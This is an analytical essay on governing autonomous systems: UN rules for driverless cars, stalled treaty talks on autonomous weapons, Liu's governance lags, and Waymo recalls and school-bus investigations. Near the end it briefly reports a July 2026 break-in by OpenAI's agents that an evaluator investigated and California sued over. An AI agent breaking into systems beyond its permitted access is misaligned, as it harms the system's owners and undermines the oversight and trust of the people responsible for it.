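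Many countries can't afford to make the same choice as Norway. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, nearly all from China, as households and factories sought an alternative to expensive and unreliable grid power. A ban on Chinese inverters there would leave many people without solar power. If Chinese companies lose European customers, they may also offer the same equipment at lower prices to poorer countries, which would then have more of it but fewer engineers than Europe to check it.

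There is little direct evidence of such a shift so far. EconoTimes reports that Yutong sold 17,149 buses abroad in 2025, 22% more than the year before. But Ruter's findings came out only in the last weeks of October, so the sales figures are too early to show whether buyers in richer countries turned away or whether the buses went elsewhere.

A country that bans imports of insecure cameras is still exposed to the same cameras in other countries. A ban on buses or inverters does protect the country that imposes it, because a Yutong bus in Lahore cannot block a street in Oslo, but Lahore remains at risk.

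Poorer countries have cheaper options. They can ban shared factory passwords, accept test results from larger markets, and require a locally controlled gateway between a vehicle and its manufacturer, as Ruter did. The gateway may become more expensive as vehicles advance. Ruter could isolate its bus easily because the bus's systems were barely integrated and about as advanced as those of a 2016 car. It warned that the next generation, with more driver support and autonomy, would be harder to secure.

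## Do rival states agree on binding rules? Driverless cars and autonomous weapons compared

A poorer country can rely on a larger market's test results only if it trusts the testers and knows what a pass means. For ordinary cars, a UN forum in Geneva has drawn up common tests for decades. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, with the support of China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. On 21 November, also in Geneva, a conference on conventional weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

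Rival states seem broadly able to agree on rules for driverless cars but not for autonomous weapons. However, the US and China have promised each other much less on driverless cars than the phrase "global rules" implies. It is also harder to establish why states agree more about cars than weapons than to show that they do.

### What the car rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations dates from 1952, according to The Star's *UN* (2024). It belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), though countries such as China, Japan and Australia also take part. The new rules apply to systems that do all the driving while switched on, not to driver assistance such as the Autopilot in the Benavides case.

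A traditional car regulation sets a test with a pass mark. For brakes it might be a stopping distance, which an engineer can measure on a track. Nobody can write a pass mark for every situation a driverless car may meet, so the drafters relied more on how the manufacturer manages risk, as Japan's representative explained in March 2026 in the session reports quoted by GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A law firm's account of the draft, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the main duties:

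- The manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers development, production and the years after the sale, with regular internal and external audits.
- It must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible.
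- It must monitor its vehicles in use, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.
- Each vehicle must record safety-related data, protect the records from tampering and let officials retrieve them in a standard format.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a foggy city. Its safety case might claim that the taxis never drive in fog too thick for their sensors, because the software measures visibility and makes the taxi pull over when visibility falls below 100 metres. The company would support this claim with thousands of fog simulations, a few hundred runs on a track and a winter of supervised driving. An official could challenge any part of the argument, for example by asking whether simulated fog affects the sensors the way real fog does. If a taxi later crashed in fog, its records should help show which part of the argument was wrong.

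Under the rules, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and UNECE expects it to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But the rules set no maximum crash rate, so two honest authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. UNECE's experts are writing guidance to make these judgements more consistent. The draft from this spring still needed restructuring before their September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

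Work on a second phase has also begun. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would have been useful in the city where every vehicle braked at once. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

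### One set of rules, two agreements

The forum's members voted twice on 24 June because they belong to two treaties with overlapping membership. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the results of both votes. Manufacturers face the same requirements under both treaties, but governments' obligations are very different.

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
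|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and the UK, but not the US, Canada or China | The US, Canada and China, as well as the EU and Japan |
| Votes needed | Four fifths of those voting | No objection from anyone voting |
| Result on 24 June | Unanimous, with more than half the parties voting | 13 countries in favour |
| What a government must do | Apply the regulation, unless it objects or opts out | Consider the regulation for its own law, if it voted in favour |
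| Must it accept vehicles approved elsewhere? | Yes, if it applies the regulation | No |

The four-fifths threshold comes from GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposals for amendments and corrigenda to existing UN Regulations* (2020), and the European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015) sets out how the 1958 agreement works after the vote. If Germany approves a driverless taxi under a regulation that Japan also applies, Japan must admit the taxi to its market without further tests. If Japanese officials find that the taxi breaks the regulation's technical requirements, they notify the German authority, which normally has three months to get the fault corrected before it must withdraw the approval. Japan can ban the taxi in the meantime and can ask for the information on which Germany based its approval.

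This resembles the certificate for national regulators that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI. If countries A and B both applied the regulation, B's officials would have a counterpart in A with a duty to respond when the fleet stopped.

Countries with few engineers could benefit most. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a requirement about the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive approved vehicles. The UK's representative answered that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A small country can therefore rely on another country's expertise, but it is also exposed to that country's mistakes.

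UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998) requires much less of governments. A government that votes for a regulation must submit it to its own rule-making process and try to decide promptly whether to adopt it. It may then reject the regulation if it explains why. If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress.

The US and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, so neither has to admit the other's vehicles. The US voted for the common rules while preparing to shut Chinese manufacturers' connected cars out of its market from model year 2027. Russia and the EU both belong to the 1958 agreement, so the regulation will bind both unless Russia objects or opts out, although Western sanctions leave little car trade for it to affect. Any government that applies the regulation can stop doing so with a year's notice.

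### Adopting a rule and applying it

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues, put their entry into force about a month away, while a UNECE official quoted by The Straits Times expected it in January 2027.

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. Under the 1958 agreement, it becomes binding six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which would take 13 objections. The EU casts its members' votes and could reach that number alone, but it supported the regulation. No manufacturer can hold an approval under the regulation until it becomes binding.

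The global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement needed no waiting period and entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote, but registration did not give it legal force in any country. Neither agreement provides for entry into force after a month.

The word "adopt" adds to the confusion because journalists use it for the forum's vote. Under the 1998 agreement, a country adopts a regulation by writing it into its own law, and applies the regulation when it starts to require compliance. By that definition, neither the US nor China has yet adopted the rules both voted for.

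China intends to go further than the global regulation. Its industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards must be specific and objective. Sidley thought the US would "almost certainly" not write the global regulation into its own rules, though the regulation might influence American officials and companies. Both countries could comply with the 1998 agreement and still end up with very different laws.

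### What the weapons conference decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol to limit autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations.

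The conference instead gave its expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Jurist, governments will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Each side can therefore take part without giving up its position.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the figure includes governments that may want very little from a treaty, and the states with the most advanced weapons matter more than others.

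Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper that it cited at the conference, it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The US preferred voluntary norms. In 2018 its delegation had argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths, in which case a ban might lead to more deaths. The Associated Press reported another reason for both countries' positions, that they want more freedom to develop such weapons.

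China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Supporters of a treaty consider the delay dangerous because governments will find it harder to give up weapons that their armies have bought and learned to use. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might view it less favourably.

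### Is existing law enough?

Russia is right that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, as they do to cyber weapons, and states are responsible for how their armed forces use them. States disagree about whether general duties, such as avoiding excessive harm to civilians, are enough to guide a commander.

Suppose a commander releases a group of drones to attack any armoured vehicle they find in an area 20 kilometres wide over the next six hours. The commander does not know exactly where or when they will strike. A drone may hit a tank in an empty field or one beside a crowded bus. The law forbids excessive harm, but it does not specify how long a commander may leave that judgement to software.

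A treaty could set such limits. In September the experts agreed on elements that mention the duration, area and targets of an attack, and a binding protocol could turn those elements into obligations. The protocol would also give a soldier, a supplier or an ally a clear rule to cite when refusing to take part.

But a fixed limit may be wrong in many settings. Six hours over open sea might endanger nobody, while ten minutes over a market could be too long. Requiring an "appropriate" duration instead would bring back much of the vagueness negotiators wanted to remove. The Red Cross has recommended banning some autonomous weapons, including those designed to target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and limiting the rest. A ban on targeting people is easier to define, but armies that want such weapons would have to give up more.

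Defence against missiles raises a different objection. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. A treaty would need to allow these systems, and could do so by treating weapons that attack only missiles differently from those that attack people or places where people may be.

The most serious objection to a treaty is that a government might comply while its rival secretly changes a software setting. Existing law has the same problem, since no inspector checks in peacetime how an army's drones would choose their targets. A treaty would deter only states that expected to lose more than they gained by cheating.

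Governments have also added specific rules to general ones before. The laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The claim that existing law suffices is therefore a poor reason to refuse negotiations, although it may be a good reason to reject a particular draft.

### A vote in the General Assembly

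Supporters of a treaty do not have to wait for consensus, because the UN General Assembly decides by majority. It can open a treaty for signature or call a conference that sets its own voting rules. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the weapons experts to finish their elements with a view to future negotiations. The US and Russia were among the five that voted against it.

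The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is a close precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text in March 2013. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed and the US never ratified it.

A majority can therefore produce a treaty, but it cannot make anyone join. The ban on anti-personnel mines shows what may follow. Governments dissatisfied with the weapons convention negotiated the ban separately in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined, but the US, Russia and China did not. The US still stopped producing the mines for decades, which supporters take as a sign that a treaty can influence outsiders. In 2024, however, the US sent some to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the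 treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 so they could use mines against an invasion.

For autonomous weapons, the choice is partly between a weak text that includes the main military powers and a stronger one that leaves them out. A strong treaty might still be worthwhile if its members buy many weapons or supply important parts, but it would do little to reassure a country whose likely enemy had not joined.

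### Autonomous ships

Shipping is a third case. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for cargo ships that run partly or wholly without a crew on board. Its negotiators agreed that every such ship must have a human master responsible for it, even if the master works on shore.

In 2025 the IMO's safety committee scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026. Governments and shipowners would then gather experience with it. A mandatory code is due by July 2030 and would take effect on 1 January 2032. The code is therefore not binding in 2026, although autonomous ships still have to meet the IMO's existing rules.

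The slow start on rules for autonomous ships suggests that trade and established inspectors may not be enough to produce agreement. Shipowners want one set of rules for all ports, and port officials already board foreign ships to check their safety. A plausible reason for the delay is that few large autonomous ships exist, so drafters have little evidence about what works. By contrast, China and the US had about 8,000 robotaxis between them at the end of 2025.

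Disputes over costs can also prevent IMO members from agreeing. In October 2025, after strong opposition from the US and Saudi Arabia, members voted 57 to 49 to delay by a year a decision on charging ships for greenhouse gas emissions. The same organisation, with the same inspectors and voting rules, handled the autonomous ship code.

### Five possible explanations

The negotiations on cars and weapons differed in at least five ways that could explain their results, and comparing only two cases cannot show which difference mattered. The mandate for weapons might have failed because of military advantage, the voting rule or several causes together. The other cases help a little in distinguishing between these explanations.

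Military advantage is the most obvious explanation. A drone that can still find its target after the enemy jams its radio link gives an army a clear advantage, while a driverless taxi does not. Each government may also fear that its rivals would ignore a limit that it obeyed, as in the security dilemma. The withdrawals from the mine treaty fit this explanation well, since those countries had accepted the ban for years and left when they felt more threatened.

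Like the weapons convention, the 1998 vehicle agreement lets a single voting party block a regulation, yet no party blocked the one on driverless cars. Critics of the weapons convention often blame consensus for the lack of a treaty, and a veto does become more of an obstacle as more governments hold one. If each government independently had a 1% chance of objecting, 13 governments would all agree about 88% of the time and 128 would all agree about 28% of the time. But the objections to a weapons treaty were not random, because the US and Russia had reasons that a different voting rule would not remove.

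Agreement may depend more on what a vote commits a government to than on how many votes a proposal needs. Governments that supported the global technical regulation could still refuse to put it into their own law, so a yes vote committed them to little. The US might have been less willing to support rules that obliged it to admit Chinese driverless taxis. The weapons experts could similarly agree on a text that each state may accept later, but many states would consider the text a failure if the main military powers could ignore it.

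Common standards also save manufacturers money. Suppose it costs €50 million to satisfy one country's regulator. A company selling in four countries with different rules would pay €200 million, but if all four accepted the same evidence, it would pay little more than €50 million. A government that later changed its rules would raise costs for its own exporters, so it has a reason to keep to the agreement. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) recommended voting for that session's rules because they would support trade, bring economies of scale and help European carmakers compete. By contrast, an army may gain from abandoning a limit on weapons.

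This explanation fits the 1958 agreement better than the 1998 one, under which the US and China do not have to recognise each other's approvals. Their companies may still pay for two sets of tests, although they can reuse some of the evidence. China also had another reason to take part, since it could influence the rules its exporters would meet abroad. China is vice-chair of the working party that drafted the rules, according to People's Daily Online's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

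The software in cars is no easier to inspect than the software in weapons. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. European authorities had approved such cars. The new driving rules depend even more on evidence that the manufacturer supplies. Officials still have leverage over manufacturers, who want permission to sell and can lose it by withholding records, whereas an army does not ask its rivals for permission to use a drone.

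The car negotiators could also rely on existing institutions. National authorities already tested and approved vehicles, and the working party on automated driving had existed since 2018. UNECE said in 2024 that the rules could be ready by mid-2026, and they were. No international body tests autonomous weapons. But governments built the vehicle institutions largely because they wanted to trade cars, so this explanation overlaps with the commercial one. The IMO's experience also shows that having inspectors does not guarantee quick agreement.

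The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the most useful comparison, because the parties to the weapons convention agreed to it by consensus, without commercial benefits, inspections or an international testing body. The US, Russia and China have all joined the ban. The table compares it with the other cases, and some entries are rough judgements.

| | Cars, 1958 agreement | Cars, 1998 agreement | Autonomous ships | Autonomous weapons | Blinding lasers |
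|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage at stake | Small | Small | Small | Large | Probably small |
| Can one state block agreement? | No | Yes | No, though members prefer consensus | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial gain from common rules | Large | Moderate | Large | Little | Little |
| Can foreign officials inspect the product? | Yes, with the maker's records | Yes, with the maker's records | Yes, in port | Rarely | Rarely |
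| Do test bodies exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Binding from January 2027 on states that apply it | Common text that states may reject | Voluntary code before a mandatory one | Talks until 2028, legal form undecided | Binding ban |

Autonomous weapons differ from every other case only in the first row, military advantage. Blinding lasers shared all their other disadvantages, and states still agreed on a treaty covering them, so military advantage is the best supported of the five explanations.

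The support is still thin. Relations between the great powers were unusually good in 1995, which may have mattered more than anything in the table. Blinding lasers may also seem militarily unimportant only because armies have since given them up. In 1995, a Chinese company was already offering one for sale.

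## Can public authorities see and respond in time?

Countries banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had put them into wide use. Rules for civilian machines usually come after people have bought the machines and officials have begun to hear about accidents.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

In 2011, the law professor Gary Marchant called this delay the "pacing problem". Technology changes faster than the law and the bodies that write it, so the gap between them grows. A company can update its fleet's driving software every few weeks, but a US federal safety standard usually takes years because the agency must publish a proposal, answer objections and be ready to defend the result in court.

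Working faster would not be enough, according to the argument in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive.

Suppose a city has 50 driverless taxis. It could require each one to have an outside lever that lets a firefighter release the brakes and push the taxi away. The levers would cost little, but nobody knows yet whether firefighters will need them. Five years later, the city has learned that they do, but it now has 10,000 taxis without levers.

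Software updates make the dilemma less severe, since an operator can take just a few days to change how 10,000 taxis drive. But updates cannot add a lever or a sensor, or give back the cars that residents sold because they could take a taxi. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to notice and cheap to correct. By that standard, a fleet with one owner is much better than the same number of separately owned machines.

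### Liu's three lags

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) applies the pacing problem to robots and divides it into three delays. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, focuses mainly on work. When mobile robots take over carrying in a warehouse, people may still pick and pack the goods. Everyone still has a job, so employment statistics do not change, even if hours and pay fall.

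| Lag | What comes late | How Liu would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Knowledge of where robots work and which tasks they take over | How often companies report, how old the reports are, and what share of robots they cover |
| Institutional | Action on a problem that officials have verified | Time from the verified signal to a formal review, an enforceable duty or funded retraining |
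| Distributive | Help for people who lose out | Time from a measurable fall in wages, hours or regional employment to the delivery of support |

Opening a formal review counts as a response, even if the review takes a year and leads to no changes, but speeches and preliminary consultations do not.

Liu proposes that large companies report which robots they use, where, for how many hours and for which tasks. A review would start automatically if, for example, robot hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. A warehouse that raised robot hours from 10,000 to 13,000 and cut workers' hours of carrying by hand from 50,000 to 44,000 would trigger a review even if it had dismissed no one. Liu calls these thresholds illustrative and expects some companies to game them, so the figures would need auditing.

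There is limited evidence that officials are already falling behind. In 2024, factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, and China installed 295,045 new ones, 54% of global demand. These are mostly conventional machines built for narrow tasks. Liu accepts that there is little direct data on robots using general AI models, and that such robots may spread slowly because sites need capital, safety certificates and new ways of working. The lack of data supports the claim about observational lag, but it also means that nobody can tell how much officials are missing, so the claim in Liu's title is a forecast.

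### Gaps in American, European and British policy

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, looked for gaps in the rules themselves. They listed the physical, informational, economic and social risks of embodied AI, then checked whether American, EU and British policies on conventional robots, autonomous vehicles and software agents would cover them. The policies covered physical harm and privacy best, and there was a serious lack of policy on job losses, inequality and concentrated power. The review left out China and most military uses, and did not claim to be exhaustive. Perlo, Robey and colleagues thank Liu for comments, so their paper and Liu's are not fully independent.

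No country in the review had a process for certifying general-purpose robots for the range of places where they might work. A car mostly stays on the road, but such a robot might work in a home, a shop and a school in the same week. Laboratories that test locks and materials are not equipped to certify it for such varied use. Perlo and colleagues also found few reliable safety tests for these robots and no laws requiring such tests.

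Rules on monitoring after the sale are vague. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that it be possible to correct a machine at all times, but doesn't specify who should do so or how. Perlo and colleagues also call the EU's record-keeping rules contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires records to be kept for a year and the AI Act for at least six months. This criticism is weaker, since a manufacturer that keeps its records for a year complies with both.

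Proposals for governing robots include compulsory testing and certification, with stricter requirements for riskier robots. Each robot would come with a document describing its training, its test results and the places where it may work. It would also carry a recorder that saves data from the minutes before an accident. Other proposals are clearer liability, more safety research, industry standards and plans to support displaced workers.

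Certification is the most important of these proposals and also the hardest to introduce soon. It depends on tests that, according to the paper itself, barely exist. A certificate based on poor tests could reassure buyers without making the robot safer.

### Europe postpones, China sets priorities

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, long before most of the robots that worry Perlo and colleagues were on sale. It then postponed some of the most important parts. A regulation of July 2026 moved the main requirements for high-risk systems back by 12 to 16 months. The dates, as Liu gives them, are now:

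- 2 August 2026 for the AI Act in general
- 20 January 2027 for the Machinery Regulation, which covers many robots
- 2 December 2027 for high-risk AI in listed uses, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers

The European Commission had argued for a delay partly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. This is a reasonable argument, but the EU set the original dates itself, and its standards bodies missed them. A robot that goes on sale in Europe in spring 2027 will have to meet the new machinery rules months before any of the postponed AI requirements apply.

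In China, a technical committee under the industry ministry released a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI on 28 February 2026. It sets priorities for standards in six areas, which should help companies and officials use the same definitions. It does not require companies to report regularly on where the robots work or what happens to the workers around them. China has been more specific about vehicles. Perlo and colleagues mention that officials announced rules on over-the-air updates, which can introduce or conceal faults.

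### From a damaged gate to a recall

American robotaxis are a better test of whether authorities are late, because dated public records exist. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, investigates possible defects in vehicles already on the road and can order a recall. Since 2021 it has also required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

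Between 2022 and late 2024, taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times (Carrier Management, 2025). Nobody was hurt. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 13 May 2024. *Unexpected ADS behavior* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 22 incidents, of which 17 were crashes, including some with parked vehicles. NHTSA learned of the crashes from Waymo's own reports and of the other incidents, such as taxis driving in the wrong lane towards oncoming traffic, from public sources.

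Waymo had corrected the software in every affected taxi by 26 December 2024, according to NHTSA's recall notice. The recall, which covered 1,212 vehicles, came in May 2025. For Waymo, a recall is a legal filing about a defect, and no taxi had to return to a garage. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, after 14 months (Husch Blackwell, *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation*, 2025).

At least 16 months passed between the first collision and the investigation, and another seven before the repair was complete. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, because it takes several taxis hitting chains to suggest a defect rather than bad luck. The damage was minor, and NHTSA estimated that only 444 vehicles were using the software when it opened the case. The delay would be harder to defend with a larger fleet or a more dangerous fault.

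### School buses after an update

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's taxis already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, Waymo installed a new release on most of its fleet that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the taxi on (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025, submitted by Waymo).

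| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Date of Waymo's first known case; a taxi passes a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected taxis |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further incidents involving school buses in Austin, Texas |
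| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA asks formally whether the fix worked |

The taxis had not hit anyone, so the companies' crash reports contained nothing about the problem. NHTSA learned of it from the media, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened its investigation quickly, 25 days after the Atlanta incident. By then, Waymo's taxis were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably occurred.

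Local officials supplied much of the evidence. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a taxi started moving while a student was crossing the street. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped operating at certain times, as the district wanted, and whether it would file a recall.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened an investigation into the January incidents and listed the school district as a party. The regulator's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

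Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the taxi. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many stopped buses the taxis met. After 100 encounters without a violation, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a violation.

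Liu's definition counts the start of the formal investigation on 17 October 2025 as the institutional response, but students in Austin were still at risk the following January. A better measure would count the time until somebody has shown that the remedy works.

### What the crash reports leave out

Under its reporting order, NHTSA learns quickly when a vehicle hits someone. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and sent the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation the day it received the report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

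NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. Both requirements apply only if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot have a shorter list of reportable crashes.

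The order does not require companies to report near misses. Some commenters wanted it to cover more kinds of incident, but NHTSA refused because this would increase the burden on companies. It estimates the present burden at 19,208 hours a year across the whole industry, roughly the work of ten full-time employees, so a somewhat longer list would be manageable. The better reason for caution is that "near miss" is hard to define, much harder than passing a school bus with its stop arm out, and that thousands of trivial reports could hide the serious ones.

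In the example of the fleet that brakes at once, the manufacturer would have to report the crash if an ambulance took the woman with the broken wrist to hospital, because the order also covers crashes that a vehicle contributed to by braking. It would not have to report that the stalled fleet had blocked other ambulances. Cities do face such disruption. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis interfering with emergency crews and nearly hitting pedestrians and cyclists.

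The reports also cannot show how safe a company is. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report their fleet size or distance driven, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies may ask to keep parts of a report confidential, including the description of what happened. The reporting deadline starts when the company learns of a crash. This hardly matters for Waymo, which owns and monitors its taxis, but the maker of a privately owned car may never learn of a crash.

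The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 raised similar questions, although it involved no physical machinery. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August, and California sued OpenAI in November, but these dates do not show who noticed the break-in first or when public authorities were told. Since January 2026, California has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but it defines these largely by injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify.

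### California uses its permit

States can sometimes act faster than the federal regulator. In April 2026, six Waymo taxis in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. In May, seven more in the San Francisco area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents, updated its software in June and filed a recall on 2 July, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

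Waymo had reacted more cautiously than it did over school buses, but this fix did not last either. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo sent out another update on 6 November, and a few days later three taxis entered closed lanes.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways after a series of incidents that it called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November.

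California could act at once because Waymo needs its permit to operate, whereas NHTSA issues no such permits. Similarly, the US government could act against Anthropic within hours in June because one company ran the models. But California's order came six months after the first incidents there, and the department had let Waymo return to freeways in June, relying on a repair that proved inadequate. A permit makes it easier to stop a fleet but does not help officials judge whether new software is safe.

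### What the fleet data show about safety

Waymo says its taxis have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo's taxis than against human drivers. Claims are a useful check because people outside Waymo file them, but the study found only two injury claims against the taxis, and Waymo wrote it with the insurer Swiss Re.

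Deaths are rarer, so assessing them takes more data. The RAND researchers' figure was 275 million miles without a death. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and, at two million or more a week, has probably driven 275 million by now. But people have died in crashes that involved Waymo taxis. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo. A count of deaths therefore has to separate crashes the software could have prevented from those it could not.

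On present evidence, the taxis probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This is an argument against suspending the whole fleet over one fault, since some passengers would go back to human drivers. But a low average injury rate can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. The taxis spend little time near stopped school buses, so even frequent violations there would barely affect the rate. Suspending service near schools at bus times would have removed most of the danger and kept most of the benefit.

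Congress has been slower than either regulator. The House of Representatives passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. In early 2026, a House subcommittee took up a new version that would require developers to prepare a safety case, as the UN driving rules do. Any bill still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Meanwhile, NHTSA relies on its general powers over vehicle defects and plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent rule.

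### When waiting is wise

An early rule can be worse than a late one. From 1968, US federal rules required cars to have sealed-beam headlamps in a few standard shapes. These were good lamps when American states first settled on them around 1940, and drivers could replace them anywhere. But European manufacturers later developed brighter and more aerodynamic designs, which remained illegal on new American cars until 1983. The same could happen if a government now required every driverless car to carry a particular sensor.

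Waiting to set a safety rule can lead to fewer injuries than acting immediately. Suppose a regulator must choose between two designs for a rule and has a 60% chance of choosing correctly today. A wrong choice would lead to 50 injuries before anyone could reverse it, so acting now would lead to 20 injuries on average. Waiting a year would lead to 10. If the regulator would learn during that year which design is right, it should wait.

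If the regulator learns nothing during the year, it is still 40% likely to choose wrongly, and the expected number of injuries rises to 30. Waiting also leads to more injuries as fleets grow. According to reports in October, Waymo planned to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000. If each year of delay then led to 50 injuries, the regulator should act immediately, unless a wrong rule would also do more damage in the larger fleet.

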